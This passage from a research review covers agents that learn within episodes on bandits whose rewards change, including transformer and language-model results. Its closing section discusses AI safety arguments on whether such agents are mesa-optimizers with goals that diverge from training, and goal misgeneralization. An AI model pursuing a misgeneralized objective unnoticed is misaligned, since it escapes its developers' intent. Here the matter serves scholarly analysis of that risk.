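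A standard test of this kind keeps a running score. For an arm whose reward probability may drop from 0.8 to 0.2, the score rises by 1 after a miss and falls by 1 after a reward, but never goes below zero. The test signals a change when the score reaches a threshold.

| Threshold | Average pulls to detect a drop, from a score of zero | Average pulls until a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.8 | 30 |
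| 3 | 4.5 | 135 |
| 4 | 6.1 | 560 |

Even the slowest of these detectors needs far fewer pulls than the 50 that the fixed-reward learner needs for its estimate to reach one half. But each false alarm discards everything the agent has learned in the episode. Someone also has to set the threshold, and the best setting depends on how often changes occur.

The detector gets data only from the arm the agent plays. *Reinforcement Learning with an Abrupt Model Change* shows more generally that the policy that earns the most reward may not be the best for detecting a change. Detection can therefore require actions that earn less reward, such as checking an arm that a bandit agent has neglected.

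### Resuming weight updates

The outer loop can also start again when the inner loop fails. Xiong, Zintgraf and colleagues (2021), in *On the Practical Consistency of Meta-Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, tested this on simulated navigation and running tasks that lay outside the training distribution. They scored each agent with

(R_adapted − R_untrained)/(R_scratch − R_untrained),

where R_adapted is the trained agent's return after adapting to the new task, R_untrained is the return of a network with its initial random weights, and R_scratch is that of an agent trained only on the new task. A score of 1 means that the agent did as well as one trained for the task from the beginning, and 0 means that it did no better than a random network. The table gives the average scores for RL² agents.

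| New task | Score with fixed weights | Score with weight updates | Steps allowed for updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach goals in a new direction | −0.49 | 0.52 | 2 million |
| The same, with reward only near the goal | 0.05 | 0.42 | 5 million |
| Run at a new speed | 0.00 | 0.78 | 2 million |
| Run as far as possible instead of at a set speed | 0.22 | 0.80 | 5 million |
| Control a different simulated body | 0.00 | 0.39 | 10 million |

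The agents mostly failed when their weights were fixed. On the first navigation task they did worse than a random network, probably because they moved confidently in the wrong direction. Updating the weights recovered much of the lost performance, and MAML, which always adapts by updating its weights, scored at least 0.80 on every task except the one that gave reward only near the goal.

MAML scored zero there because it searched only in the direction where goals had been in training. It never found a reward, so it had no reward signal to update on. A bandit agent that never tries a neglected arm would have a similar problem, because its weight updates cannot reflect rewards it does not collect.

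A person or a detector also has to determine when to start the updates. Leaving them on all the time avoids this, but Xiong and colleagues found that doing so could slightly reduce performance on familiar tasks.

The number of steps matters most when rewards change, because updates that take two million steps cannot follow individual swaps. If two arms swapped every 25 trials, they would swap 80,000 times in that period. Such slow updates could still retrain the inner loop for a new pattern of change, provided that the pattern lasts long enough. Wang and colleagues also used two million pulls to train their two-armed bandit network from scratch.

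Faster updates may be possible if they apply only to part of the agent. *METTA* (2026) describes an agent that updates a neural memory by gradient steps during an episode and separately stores evidence from earlier episodes. The agent adapted better to unseen families of simulated robot-arm tasks, but each task stayed fixed while the agent worked on it. The paper leaves changing rewards to future work and suggests giving the memory information about how recent each piece of evidence is.

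*Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (2026) tests changes in the middle of a run. Its agent, Disco, learns with an update rule that was itself learned in earlier training. In the video game Breakout, the researchers reversed the effect of the actions. Disco scored 9.8 before the switch and 8.8 at the end of the run. Two standard algorithms, advantage actor-critic and proximal policy optimization, ended at 5.2 and 5.3, though final scores alone do not show how much of the gap came from the switch.

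The kind of change mattered here as well. When the researchers reversed what the agent observed, Disco scored 0.99 on a normalized scale and advantage actor-critic scored 0.33. When they reversed the sign of the rewards, both scored close to 1. The researchers also froze the recurrent state of Disco's update rule, and that version scored 1.00 after the observation reversal. The agent's weights were still changing, so weight learning was enough for recovery in that test. These results don't show how a recurrent agent with frozen weights would cope with the same reversals.

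## Transformer agents that learn from a context window

A recurrent agent has to store everything it remembers in a hidden state of fixed size. A transformer agent instead keeps its past actions and rewards in its input, the context window, and processes them again before every choice. Both kinds of agent can improve while their weights stay frozen, by using the actions and rewards in their input or memory. This is called in-context reinforcement learning.

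### What an outdated trial does

A transformer looks up past trials through a mechanism called attention. Before each choice, it computes a score s_i for every past trial i, based on that trial's content and the network's current activity. It then turns the scores into weights that add up to 1 and forms a weighted sum:

w_i = exp(s_i) / (sum over j of exp(s_j)), result = sum over i of w_i·v_i,

where v_i is the information it takes from trial i. Suppose that v_i is the reward from the i-th pull of one arm. If all the scores are equal, the result is the plain average of the rewards. If the score drops by d for each pull of age, the result over a long history is the same as that of a delta rule with learning rate 1 − exp(−d). A drop of 0.105 per pull corresponds to a learning rate of 0.1, and a drop of 0.69 to a rate of 0.5.

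A delta rule applies its learning rate once, when an outcome arrives, and then keeps only the blended estimate, whereas a transformer can reweigh the original outcomes before every choice. In the earlier example, an arm gave 40 rewards in 50 pulls before its reward probability dropped to 0.2. If the arm gives 4 rewards in the next 20 pulls, a transformer that starts from a uniform prior and weighs all 70 pulls equally estimates the reward probability as 45/72, or 0.63. If it uses only the last 20 pulls, it estimates 5/22, or 0.23.

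Forgetting in a transformer is also reversible. After two misses in a row, a recurrent agent may open its gates and overwrite a good estimate that took 50 pulls to build. If the misses were bad luck, it has to rebuild the estimate, unless other units kept a copy. A transformer can ignore the old pulls for a few trials and then use them again. This also helps when an earlier set of reward probabilities returns.

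The drawback is that old trials do not lose influence automatically. The formula above can make a weight very small but never zero. If an outdated trial scores 5 lower than a recent one, its weight is only 0.7% as large. But 1,000 such trials together weigh about as much as seven recent ones, so alongside 20 recent trials they still make up a quarter of the total weight. Run and Ding call this kind of failure context inertia and point out that a longer context window supplies more evidence, some of which can be invalid.

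Each new choice also takes more computation as the history grows. The context window has a limited length, so the oldest trials drop out once it is full, as in a sliding-window algorithm.

### Two ways to train on recorded data

Researchers can train a transformer agent with reinforcement learning, as in RL². Two other methods train it on recorded data, and with either one the agent may or may not learn to forget.

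Algorithm distillation, which Run and Ding trace to Laskin and colleagues (2023), trains a transformer to imitate a learning algorithm:

1. Run an ordinary learning algorithm on many tasks and record its actions and rewards, from its clumsy start to its later success.
2. Train the transformer to predict each action from the history before it.
3. Freeze the weights and let the transformer act, with its own actions and rewards filling the context window.

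Because the algorithm improves during each recording, the transformer can predict later actions well only if it learns how past rewards lead to better choices. Imitation can work well, as it did when Duan and colleagues' network learned to copy the Gittins index.

How the transformer responds to changing rewards depends on the recordings it was trained on. If the rewards in them never changed, actions that had worked well kept working, and the transformer may learn to keep choosing whatever worked earlier. If the rewards did change, it can learn to abandon an arm, but a perfect imitator would do so no faster than the original algorithm. In the earlier example, a delta rule with a learning rate of 0.1 still preferred the worse arm six pulls after the change point, and a perfect imitator of that rule would too.

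Some developers filter the recordings to make improvement easier to learn. Run and Ding warn against simply removing low-reward episodes, because the trials that reveal a change often earn little reward.

A decision-pretrained transformer learns to predict the best action instead of the next recorded one. *In-Context Curiosity* (2025) describes the usual procedure. Developers collect histories from sampled tasks, train the transformer on them by supervised learning, and then have it choose actions by sampling from its predictions. Ortega and colleagues had earlier analysed this training method, which leads to Thompson sampling.

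In a changing bandit, the correct answer must be the arm that is best at the time. In the earlier two-armed example with a hazard rate of 0.04, the predicted chance that the current arm is better should therefore fall to 49% after a long run of rewards followed by two misses. Training on such data penalizes a transformer whenever it stays too confident. If the arms never swapped in training, the same two misses should hardly affect the transformer's prediction.

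Decision pretraining also depends on which histories the training data include. *In-Context Curiosity* reports that performance on bandits with Gaussian rewards fell when the test tasks varied more than the training tasks. An extra training signal that favored hard-to-predict arms made this drop smaller. A sudden change in rewards can likewise produce a history unlike any in the training data.

Run and Ding suggest checking whether the training data contain histories in which useful evidence becomes invalid, and whether the training objective then favors a change in behavior. Having many tasks does not guarantee this. If each context window comes from a single unchanging task, the transformer learns to identify tasks but gets no practice resolving conflicts between old and new evidence.

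*When Context Sticks* (2026) shows that such conflicts can be a problem even without exploration. Its transformers received misleading examples of a task, followed by correct ones. Just a few misleading examples could make their predictions much worse, and the order of tasks in training affected how well they recovered.

### A regret guarantee for changing rewards

Chen, Ito and Imaizumi (2025), in *Optimal Dynamic Regret by Transformers for Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning*, prove that a transformer trained to imitate a suitable algorithm can track changing rewards about as well as any method can in the worst case. Their measure is dynamic regret, which compares the agent with the best choice at each moment, like the moving benchmark for the monkeys' task. They describe the amount of change with two numbers:

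- J is 1 plus the number of times that the rewards change.
- Δ is the total size of the changes, counting the largest change in any arm's average reward each time.

One swap between reward probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 gives J = 2 and Δ = 0.6. With enough training data and a large enough network, the regret over T trials is at most about

min{√(J·T), Δ^(1/3)·T^(2/3) + √T},

ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

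The T^(2/3) comes from balancing two sources of lost reward. Suppose an agent discards its data every w trials. Relearning the arms loses about √w each time, or T/√w in total. Using outdated data loses up to about w·Δ in total, because each change can affect up to w trials. The two losses are equal when w = (T/Δ)^(2/3), and each is then Δ^(1/3)·T^(2/3). For T = 1,000 and Δ = 1, the agent should restart every 100 trials, and each loss is about 100.

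If Δ stays at 1 while T grows to a million, this term grows to 10,000, so the regret per trial falls from 0.1 to 0.01. An earlier result for transformers that imitate a form of Thompson sampling has a rate of Δ^(1/4)·T^(3/4), which is about 32,000 for the same Δ and T.

With a constant hazard rate h, J grows as h·T, so √(J·T) is about T·√h. The bound on regret per trial therefore stays at about √h instead of falling to zero.

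#### The algorithm inside the construction

The transformer in the proof imitates MASTER, an algorithm by Wei and Luo (2021) that does not require advance information about how often or how much the rewards will change. MASTER runs copies of an ordinary bandit algorithm on several time scales. In a block of 256 trials, for example, one copy runs throughout. At every fourth trial, MASTER also starts a four-trial copy with probability 1/8, and at every 64th trial it starts a 64-trial copy with probability 1/2. The shortest copy running at any moment makes the choices.

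A new copy starts without old data, so it explores the arms again. This gives MASTER a way to discover that a neglected arm has improved. Two tests decide when to discard everything and restart:

- The average reward of a finished copy is well above the lowest optimistic forecast since the block began, which suggests that some arm has improved.
- The optimistic forecasts are on average well above the actual rewards, which suggests that the rewards have become worse.

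Chen and colleagues build each part out of standard transformer components. The input contains several copies of the history, one for each time scale. The network sets the entries outside the active copy to zero and extracts the random numbers it needs from the data. A two-layer block carries out the restart. The construction needs only two attention heads, or as many as the ordinary bandit algorithm needs if that is more, but its layers must be very wide. The formal proof is for this modified input, and Chen and colleagues outline how to extend it to a standard transformer.

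#### Assumptions and training

The theorem assumes that the ordinary bandit algorithm produces optimistic forecasts that stay reliable as long as the rewards have changed only a little, and that a transformer can imitate the algorithm as closely as desired. Earlier work had proved the second assumption for Thompson sampling and for LinUCB, a version of UCB for arms with known features.

Imperfect training adds two more terms to the bound. One grows with the imitation error ε, and the other grows roughly as T²/√N, where N is the number of recorded histories. To bring both down to about √T, Chen and colleagues require ε to be at most 1/T³ and N to be at least a constant times T³·log T.

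If the unstated constants are 1, even a short game of 200 trials needs about 42 million histories and layers about 12 billion units wide. The data requirement could be larger, because the proof treats the complexity of the set of candidate networks as a constant, although the required width grows with T.

The construction proves that a transformer can represent a near-optimal algorithm for changing rewards, but it is weaker evidence that training will find one. The theorem applies to the network in a finite set that best fits the recorded choices, and gradient descent may not reach that network. The proof also takes a bound on imitation error that Chen and colleagues derive for one specially constructed network and applies it to the network that training selects.

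There is more evidence about training itself for fixed tasks. *From Policy Evaluation to Off-Policy Control* (2026) studies how training can produce Q-learning, a standard way of estimating the value of actions, inside a two-layer transformer. When tested on 512 new tasks with their weights frozen, the trained networks earned nearly as much reward as the policies they had learned from. Each context came from a single task, so the networks did not have to recognize outdated evidence.

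Chen and colleagues note that their bound makes no assumption about how much the rewards change in the training data. This is possible because the proof requires the transformer to stay close to MASTER after every possible history. A network trained on a limited set of histories may not stay that close, and their experiments suggest that the training data matter a great deal.

### Testing transformers on reversing rewards

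Chen and colleagues trained transformers of the GPT-2 type, with 16 layers and 16 attention heads, on bandits with ten arms per round. The average reward of an arm depended on 32 known features and a hidden set of weights. In the harder of two conditions, they multiplied the rewards by

cos(2πbt),

where t is the round and b sets how fast the rewards oscillate. Whenever the cosine changes sign, the best arm becomes the worst.

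| b | Rounds between reversals | Used for |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 100 | Training |
| 0.010 | 50 | Training |
| 0.015 | 33 | Training |
| 0.018 | 28 | Test |
| 0.020 | 25 | Training |
| 0.025 | 20 | Test |

Chen and colleagues trained the transformer on 100,000 samples for each training value of b and tested it over 200 rounds. At b = 0.018, which lies between two training values, the transformer had lower regret than LinUCB, Thompson sampling and the versions of both that used MASTER. At b = 0.025, outside the training range, it no longer outperformed them. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the training data's limited coverage of fast changes.

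The success at b = 0.018 may also be partly due to predictable timing. Each run started at the same point of the cosine, so a network could estimate b from the first few rewards and predict the later reversals. Random change points would rule this out.

In the easier condition, rewards were between 0 and 1 for most of a 1,000-round game but rose to between 3 and 4 during two periods of about 50 rounds. The transformer did well here too, although its training rewards had all been between 0 and 1. But the description doesn't indicate that the best arm changed, so an agent may not have needed to forget anything.

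### Measuring recovery

Total regret combines the cost of slow recovery with the cost of ordinary mistakes. Run and Ding therefore propose separate measures. The recovery time after a change at trial τ is the smallest k for which

average of J(τ + k), …, J(τ + k + w − 1) ≥ α · (average of the best possible J over the same trials).

Here J(t) is the expected reward on trial t (unrelated to the number of changes above), w is the length of the averaging window, and α is the fraction of the best possible reward that counts as recovery.

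Comparing two imaginary agents shows what this adds to average reward. Both play arms with reward probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. The steady agent picks the better arm on 95% of trials, even immediately after a swap. The slow agent picks the worse arm for the first 50 trials after a swap and the better arm on all other trials. The table uses w = 10 and α = 0.9.

| | Steady agent | Slow agent |
|---|---|---|
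| Average reward, one swap in 1,000 trials | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Recovery time, in trials | 0 | 49 |
| Average reward, a swap every 100 trials | 0.77 | 0.50 |

With one swap, the average rewards are the same. If swaps become ten times as common, the slow agent does no better than guessing.

An agent can recover slowly from a change for several reasons, such as having too little new evidence or relying too much on old evidence. To distinguish these causes, Run and Ding propose giving a frozen agent the same evidence from after the change twice, once alone and once with successful trials from before the change. The difference in performance measures how sensitive the agent is to outdated context. For the arm whose reward probability dropped to 0.2, adding the old trials raises an equal-weight learner's estimate from 0.23 to 0.63, which reverses its choice if its estimate for the other arm is 0.5.

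In a further test, the rewards change a second time, back to their original values. An agent that discards old evidence too readily will recover quickly from the first change but have to relearn the original rewards after the second. Good performance after both changes would show that an agent can ignore old trials without losing the information in them.

*Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (2026) applies a similar idea to language-model agents that can use many equivalent tools. Partway through the test, some tools stop working without notice, and the test measures whether the agent keeps using them.

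### Language models on changing bandits

Large language models are also transformers, but their developers train them mainly on text rather than bandit tasks. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans*, tested six of these models on a drifting four-armed bandit with 300 rounds, the same kind of task that Tuzsus and colleagues used for recurrent networks. Before each choice, the prompt listed all the model's past choices and rewards.

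Of the six models, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 normally answer directly, while o3-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1 can write out a chain of reasoning first. Zhang and colleagues ran each model 15 times per setting and compared the results with data from 31 people.

The arms started with average payoffs of 20, 40, 60 and 80 and drifted randomly while being pulled towards 50. On average, an arm's distance from 50 halves in about 42 rounds, so an early leader tends to lose much of its advantage. The rate at which the models chose the arm with the highest average reward so far peaked around round 50 and then fell. UCB's rate peaked similarly early. Zhang and colleagues interpret this pattern as overcommitting early, as if the rewards were fixed, and adjusting late. People's behavior was steadier.

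People had the lowest regret. The models that answered directly accumulated regret much faster, but reasoning reduced it substantially. Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1 came close to the human level and did better than the standard algorithms, which were designed for fixed rewards.

Zhang and colleagues fitted a choice model similar to the one used for the recurrent networks, in which a positive φ means that the agent seeks out uncertain arms. People's φ was about 0.9, but φ for Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 stayed negative even when the prompt encouraged them to reason. Tuzsus and colleagues' recurrent networks also had a slightly negative φ, yet they matched people's regret, so not seeking out uncertain arms does not alone explain the language models' higher regret. The language models' choices were also more random than people's.

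Other language models instead change their choices too rarely. *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026) tested models on two arms with fixed and equal reward probabilities. With settings that made their output nearly deterministic, DeepSeek and Gemini-2.5 switched arms after only 3% of misses and GPT-4.1 after 9%. Switching rarely doesn't reduce reward when the arms are equally good. But if an arm's reward probability fell to 0.2 and the models kept switching at these rates, DeepSeek and Gemini-2.5 would take about 42 trials on average to leave it, and GPT-4.1 about 14. The rates depend on the settings. Gemini-2.5 switched after 51% of misses when the arms were unequal and its output was much more random.

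*Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) tested Centaur, a language model trained to predict people's choices in psychology experiments, on a reversal task. For 50 trials, one arm gave a reward with probability 0.8 and the other with probability 0.2, and then the probabilities swapped. Centaur's preference for the previously better arm weakened only a little on average, and in some runs not at all, even though its training data had included a similar task with several reversals. Because Centaur was trained to match people's choices rather than to maximize reward, this result mainly shows that it fails to reproduce how people adapt.

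Models may do better when feedback is less noisy. In the Wisconsin card sorting task, a player must find a sorting rule that changes without warning. The feedback on each card is reliable, so a single error after a run of correct answers is much stronger evidence of a change than one unrewarded choice in a bandit task. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) reports efficient rule learning and strong overall performance on the card sorting task.

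Most of these models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may handle changing bandits much better, especially since reasoning already helped so much. More recent evidence comes from a different kind of task. *AdaExploreBench* (October 2026) tests language-model agents in environments where one factor sometimes replaces another as the cause of an outcome, and a factor's effect sometimes reverses. In 17.7% of episodes, agents detected both replacements but missed the reversal, while the opposite pattern occurred in 4.1%. *AdaExploreBench* suggests that agents hold on to old beliefs about how a factor works. But to identify a reversal, an agent has to get the direction of the effect right both before and after the change, so in some of these episodes the agent may already have had the direction wrong before the change.

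## Whether the learned updating is an optimizer inside the agent

A trained agent with frozen weights follows an updating procedure that nobody wrote. Some AI safety researchers worry that training could produce procedures like this that are themselves optimizers, with goals other than the ones developers trained for. In 2020, bandit agents became a test case in an argument about how likely that is.

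### The argument over Botvinick's account

Matthew Botvinick, a neuroscientist at DeepMind and a co-author of Wang's, said in an interview that his group had trained a recurrent network with one learning algorithm and was surprised to find that a second one had appeared in the network's activity. This seemed to require only memory, training by reinforcement learning, and a series of similar tasks.

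Adam Scholl took this as a fairly clear case of a learned optimizer, and as tentative evidence that training has a strong tendency to produce them. Abram Demski, who works on the theory of agents, at first called it significant evidence. After hearing the objections, he thought it was only a little evidence, but he was still more worried than before about learned optimizers with the wrong goals.

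Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, raised the main objection, which was that he thought nothing surprising had happened. If the better arm differs between episodes and the agent can't see which one it is, any policy that gets high reward has to depend on what has happened so far. A bandit agent uses its past rewards to choose an arm, just as a network playing the video game Pong uses the ball's position to move the paddle. Shah was happy to call this a learning algorithm, but he denied that it was evidence about whether the network searches.

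*Where Do Human Heuristics Come From?* (2019) switches easily between the two descriptions of its recurrent agent, presenting it first as a free-standing reinforcement learning algorithm that runs in its recurrent activity, then as an ordinary policy for an environment in which the current task is hidden.

Evan Hubinger, another safety researcher, agreed with Shah that the experiments provide no evidence about the network's internal structure. He also argued that if acting well requires learning, the network has to do that learning itself, in its activity, because the outer loop gets its information only after the agent has acted. This is true of Wang and colleagues' bandit agents, whose weights changed only after the last trial of an episode.

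Shah and Hubinger have a point, because the effect had precedents. These include the 2001 work by Younger and colleagues and a 2002 overview of fixed-weight adaptation by Prokhorov, Feldkamp and Tyukin, which Wang and colleagues themselves cited. Even so, *Deep Reinforcement Learning and its Neuroscientific Implications* (2020) presents the effect as novel. The experimenters also supplied the reward input, the resets and the varied tasks, so the learning was spontaneous only in the sense that nobody wrote the update rule.

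Shah's argument does not settle what kind of rule the learned updating is. Nevan Wichers suggested that a policy could use a crude heuristic, such as usually picking the option that has recently given the most reward. Gwern Branwen replied that these networks track the evidence an ideal Bayesian learner would need. Later comparisons by Mikulik and colleagues support that reply for simple bandits, but a Bayesian learner, like a crude heuristic, need not perform any search.

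### Testing the agents against the definition

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that internally searches a space of possible outputs, plans, policies or the like for elements that score high on an objective "explicitly represented within the system". The paper calls the training algorithm the base optimizer. If the training algorithm produces a model that is itself an optimizer, that model is a mesa-optimizer (*mesa* is meant as the opposite of *meta*), and its objective is the mesa-objective.

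The safety concern is that the mesa-objective may match the training objective only during training. Suppose an agent earns reward for reaching doors, and every door in training is red. The agent may learn to seek red things instead of doors, and nobody will notice until it meets a blue door.

Behavior alone does not show whether something is an optimizer in this sense. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle without doing any search, because the person who designed it did the searching. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Hubinger called the definition "very mechanistic".

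For the bandit agents, the base optimizer is actor-critic training, and its objective is expected return. The rest of the definition is harder to apply.

The network turns its hidden state into a probability for each arm in a single pass. An image classifier also scores every label, and Hubinger and colleagues say that classifiers in general do not optimize, so scoring both arms does not by itself show that the network searches over them. None of the bandit experiments shows a network internally trying out one arm, then the other, and comparing the results.

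**Does it search over estimates?** This is a better case for calling the agent an optimizer. Hubinger and colleagues count learning algorithms as optimizers because they look through possible parameters and improve them against an objective. The delta rule fits that description. Take the squared error of an estimate,

E = ½(r − Q)².

The slope of half the squared error, ½(r − Q)², with respect to Q is −(r − Q), so one step of gradient descent with step size a changes Q by a(r − Q), as the delta rule does. A network that ran this rule in its hidden state would be using gradient descent to adjust one number, Q.

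But the objective here is an accurate forecast, not a high reward. The rule also never calculates E or compares two values of Q, so it probably doesn't represent its objective explicitly. An agent can get equally good estimates without anything like a search. For an arm with a fixed reward probability, the formula (s + 1)/(n + 2) gives the best estimate directly from the number of rewards, s, and the number of pulls, n. Whether the agent is an optimizer would then depend on which formula the network uses, even if the choices were the same. Ji-An and colleagues also found that, in the two-stage task, trained agents behaved as if they were inferring the situation rather than adjusting running values.

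The critic's forecast of future reward is the obvious candidate for an objective inside the agent, but it is a single number for the whole situation, with no separate score for each arm. In the 2016 bandit agent, the forecast does not feed back into the choice, so disconnecting the critic after training would not change how the agent chooses. In the 2018 dopamine simulation, the choosing network did receive the critic's prediction error. The forecast therefore contributed to a signal about the last outcome, but it did not rate the next options.

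The experiments have shown learning in recurrent activity, but not a mesa-optimizer as Hubinger and colleagues defined the term in 2019. These authors are not quite consistent about this. In their main text, they report the results as claims and say that this research "seems the closest to producing mesa-optimizers". In a footnote, they go further and cite Duan and colleagues as having helped demonstrate that recurrent networks can learn optimization algorithms.

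### Search and control

In *Selection vs Control*, Demski separates two things that people call optimization. Selection means examining many candidates and keeping a good one, as a planner does with possible routes. Control means steering the one course of events that actually happens, as a thermostat does. Demski thinks Hubinger and colleagues' definition leaves out something important because it covers only selection. He does not want to restrict the word "optimization" to either kind.

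During play, a bandit agent looks like a controller, because every pull is real and the agent can't take it back. The search happened earlier, in the outer loop, and may have left behind some behavior that looks like planning. In the eleven-armed bandit, the agent gives up reward on its first pull to learn where the target is. This first pull is the same in every episode, so the weights can store it, even though it looks like foresight. In the two-stage task, a fixed mapping from the current belief to an action is also enough, so the agent need not compute the transitions each time.

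Hubinger and colleagues' example of a network that does search is TreeQN, whose designers built in a tree of possible futures for it to evaluate. Jensen describes an agent closer to the ones discussed here, which extends Wang and colleagues' 2018 model. Its recurrent activity updates the policy from imagined experience, using a learned model of the environment. Because this agent evaluates actions it has not taken, it comes much closer to meeting the definition. One test would be to cut the imagined experience short and see whether the agent's choices get worse.

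Demski pointed out that a controller that learns can adapt to situations nobody planned for, so it may be less harmless than it sounds. He also doubted that there is a clear line between learning and having a good model. For example, if rain always lasts two days, a network that forecasts the weather learns only that rule. If rainy spells vary in length, it predicts another wet day after the first, which looks a little like learning from one example. If the pattern keeps changing, the network has to infer the current pattern from recent days to forecast well, and it starts to resemble a general learning algorithm.

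Demski would reserve the term "mesa-learner" for a system with a general method, rather than one that recognizes which familiar task it is in. He didn't know which kind the bandit agents were. They had trouble with independent arms after training on linked ones, which suggests they are closer to recognizing familiar tasks.

Wu, Wang and Yao (2026), in *What Algorithm Can Transformers Learn in Closed-Loop Interaction?*, offer a more exact way to compare an agent with candidate algorithms. They describe any interactive learner by a state, an update and a decision rule:

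s_(t+1) = U(s_t, a_t, x_t), with a_t drawn from G(s_t),

where a_t is the action and x_t is what comes back. They then look for histories on which the candidates disagree. If the agent's choice probabilities are within ε of one candidate on average, and every two candidates are more than 2ε apart, that candidate is the closest one. For the ideal learners with hazard rates of 0.04 and 0.004, a long run of rewards followed by two misses is such a history, because only the first learner switches.

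Wu and colleagues say that this identifies the nearest candidate, not the algorithm inside the agent. Any policy for a game of limited length fits their scheme, since the whole history can always serve as the state. Describing an agent as a state plus an update therefore can't show that it contains a separate learner. To find out whether the agent searches, researchers would have to intervene on its activity, as Foucault and Meyniel did for precision.

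### Reward as input and reward as training signal

After an experimenter freezes the weights, reward no longer trains the agent. It is only an input, and the experimenter can replace it with any signal.

The ideal learner from the two-armed example shows what to expect. The arms pay with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2 and swap with a hazard rate of 0.04. Suppose the learner starts out unsure which arm is better and normally picks the better one on 85% of trials.

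| Signal it receives | What it does | Average actual reward |
|---|---|---|
| True outcomes | Picks the better arm on 85% of trials | 0.71 |
| Always a miss | Alternates between the arms | 0.50 |
| Always a reward | Stays with its first arm | 0.50 |
| Reversed outcomes | Picks the better arm on 15% of trials | 0.29 |

When the outcomes are reversed, the good arm looks exactly like a bad one to the learner, so it pursues the wrong arm as competently as it used to pursue the right one. Nothing in its activity can reveal the mistake, and the actual reward could correct it only by changing the weights.

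These figures are calculations, but Wang and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind in their dopamine simulation. The frozen agent's preferences followed the altered signal instead of the actual payouts.

The weights determine what the reward signal means to the agent, so we can't conclude that its goal is a high signal. In the eleven-armed bandit, the agent uses the informative arm's payout to identify which arm to pull, so a payout of 0.2 sends it to arm 2. If the input had been reversed throughout training while the outer loop still used the true reward, training would have favored a network that leaves an arm when it sees ones. The weights also encode how much later rewards count. This comes from the discount factor in training, and no input at test time resets it.

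#### Evidence or goal

An agent might treat the signal as evidence about which arm is good, or its objective might be the signal itself. Hubinger and colleagues draw a related distinction between a model that has absorbed the training objective into its own objective and one whose objective points to information about the training objective.

To tell these apart, Hubinger proposed training an agent that receives its previous reward as an input, then changing that input at test time. An agent that had internalized the original objective should either keep pursuing the original reward or do poorly on both the original and the new one. An agent that had learned to follow the input should pursue the new signal. He suggested comparing this agent with agents that never see their reward and agents that see in advance what reward each action would give.

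A bandit task is poorly suited to this experiment because the good arm changes from episode to episode and has no visible mark. The agent has only the reward signal to go by, so it will follow a false signal whatever its objective is. A maze with a visible target would be better, because the agent could keep heading for the target after the reward signal had moved elsewhere.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) defines goals by behavior. Under its definition, an agent's goal has misgeneralized if the agent earns little reward in a new environment but its actions are more likely under a mix of reward-pursuing agents than under a mix of simple devices. A bandit agent with a reversed signal meets the first condition, but it is doubtful that it meets the second. Its choices would be explained about as well by a very simple device that stays with an arm after ones and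 leaves it after a few zeros.

Wu and colleagues also separated reward's role in training from its role as evidence within an episode. Their agents had to identify a hidden target using noisy tools, each of which carried a penalty, and the episode ended when they gave an answer. The reward for a correct answer came too late to inform any choice, so the agents learned within an episode only from what the tools returned. Agents trained on the final outcome developed different decision policies from agents trained on step-by-step scores. When the researchers brought the step-by-step scores closer to the final outcome, the decisions shifted accordingly. This shows that a training reward can shape how an agent uses its evidence even when the reward is not part of that evidence.

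#### Rewards in a language model's prompt

Language models provide a further comparison, because experimenters can put rewards in the prompt of a model that nobody trained on that particular signal. The results conflict:

- *LLMs Are In-Context Bandit Reinforcement Learners* (2024) gave Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B their own past predictions along with rewards. Their accuracy rose well above what they managed without examples. With the rewards removed or inverted, almost none of the gain was left, though one version of the method coped with 10% of the rewards being wrong.
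- *Reward Is Enough* (2025) found that performance dropped when all rewards in the prompt were zero. It measured the best answer so far, which can only rise with more attempts, but a control that asked for new answers without showing rewards did significantly worse.
- Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, tested six models on four benchmarks. Flipping, randomizing or removing the rewards left the improvement almost unchanged, even when the prompt told the models to explore or to reason about rewards.

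The tasks may partly explain the difference. A model needs rewards to improve when nothing else indicates which label is correct, but it can improve without them when its earlier attempts are themselves useful examples. Kwon and colleagues conclude that this kind of improvement is closer to learning from examples than to reinforcement learning.

Inverting the rewards is the most informative test, because it should drive a trained bandit agent to the worse arm, well below chance. In the 2024 experiments, inversion mostly just removed the benefit, and in Kwon and colleagues' experiments it had little effect. A model that improves equally well when its rewards are flipped is not optimizing those rewards, even though its performance keeps rising with fixed weights.
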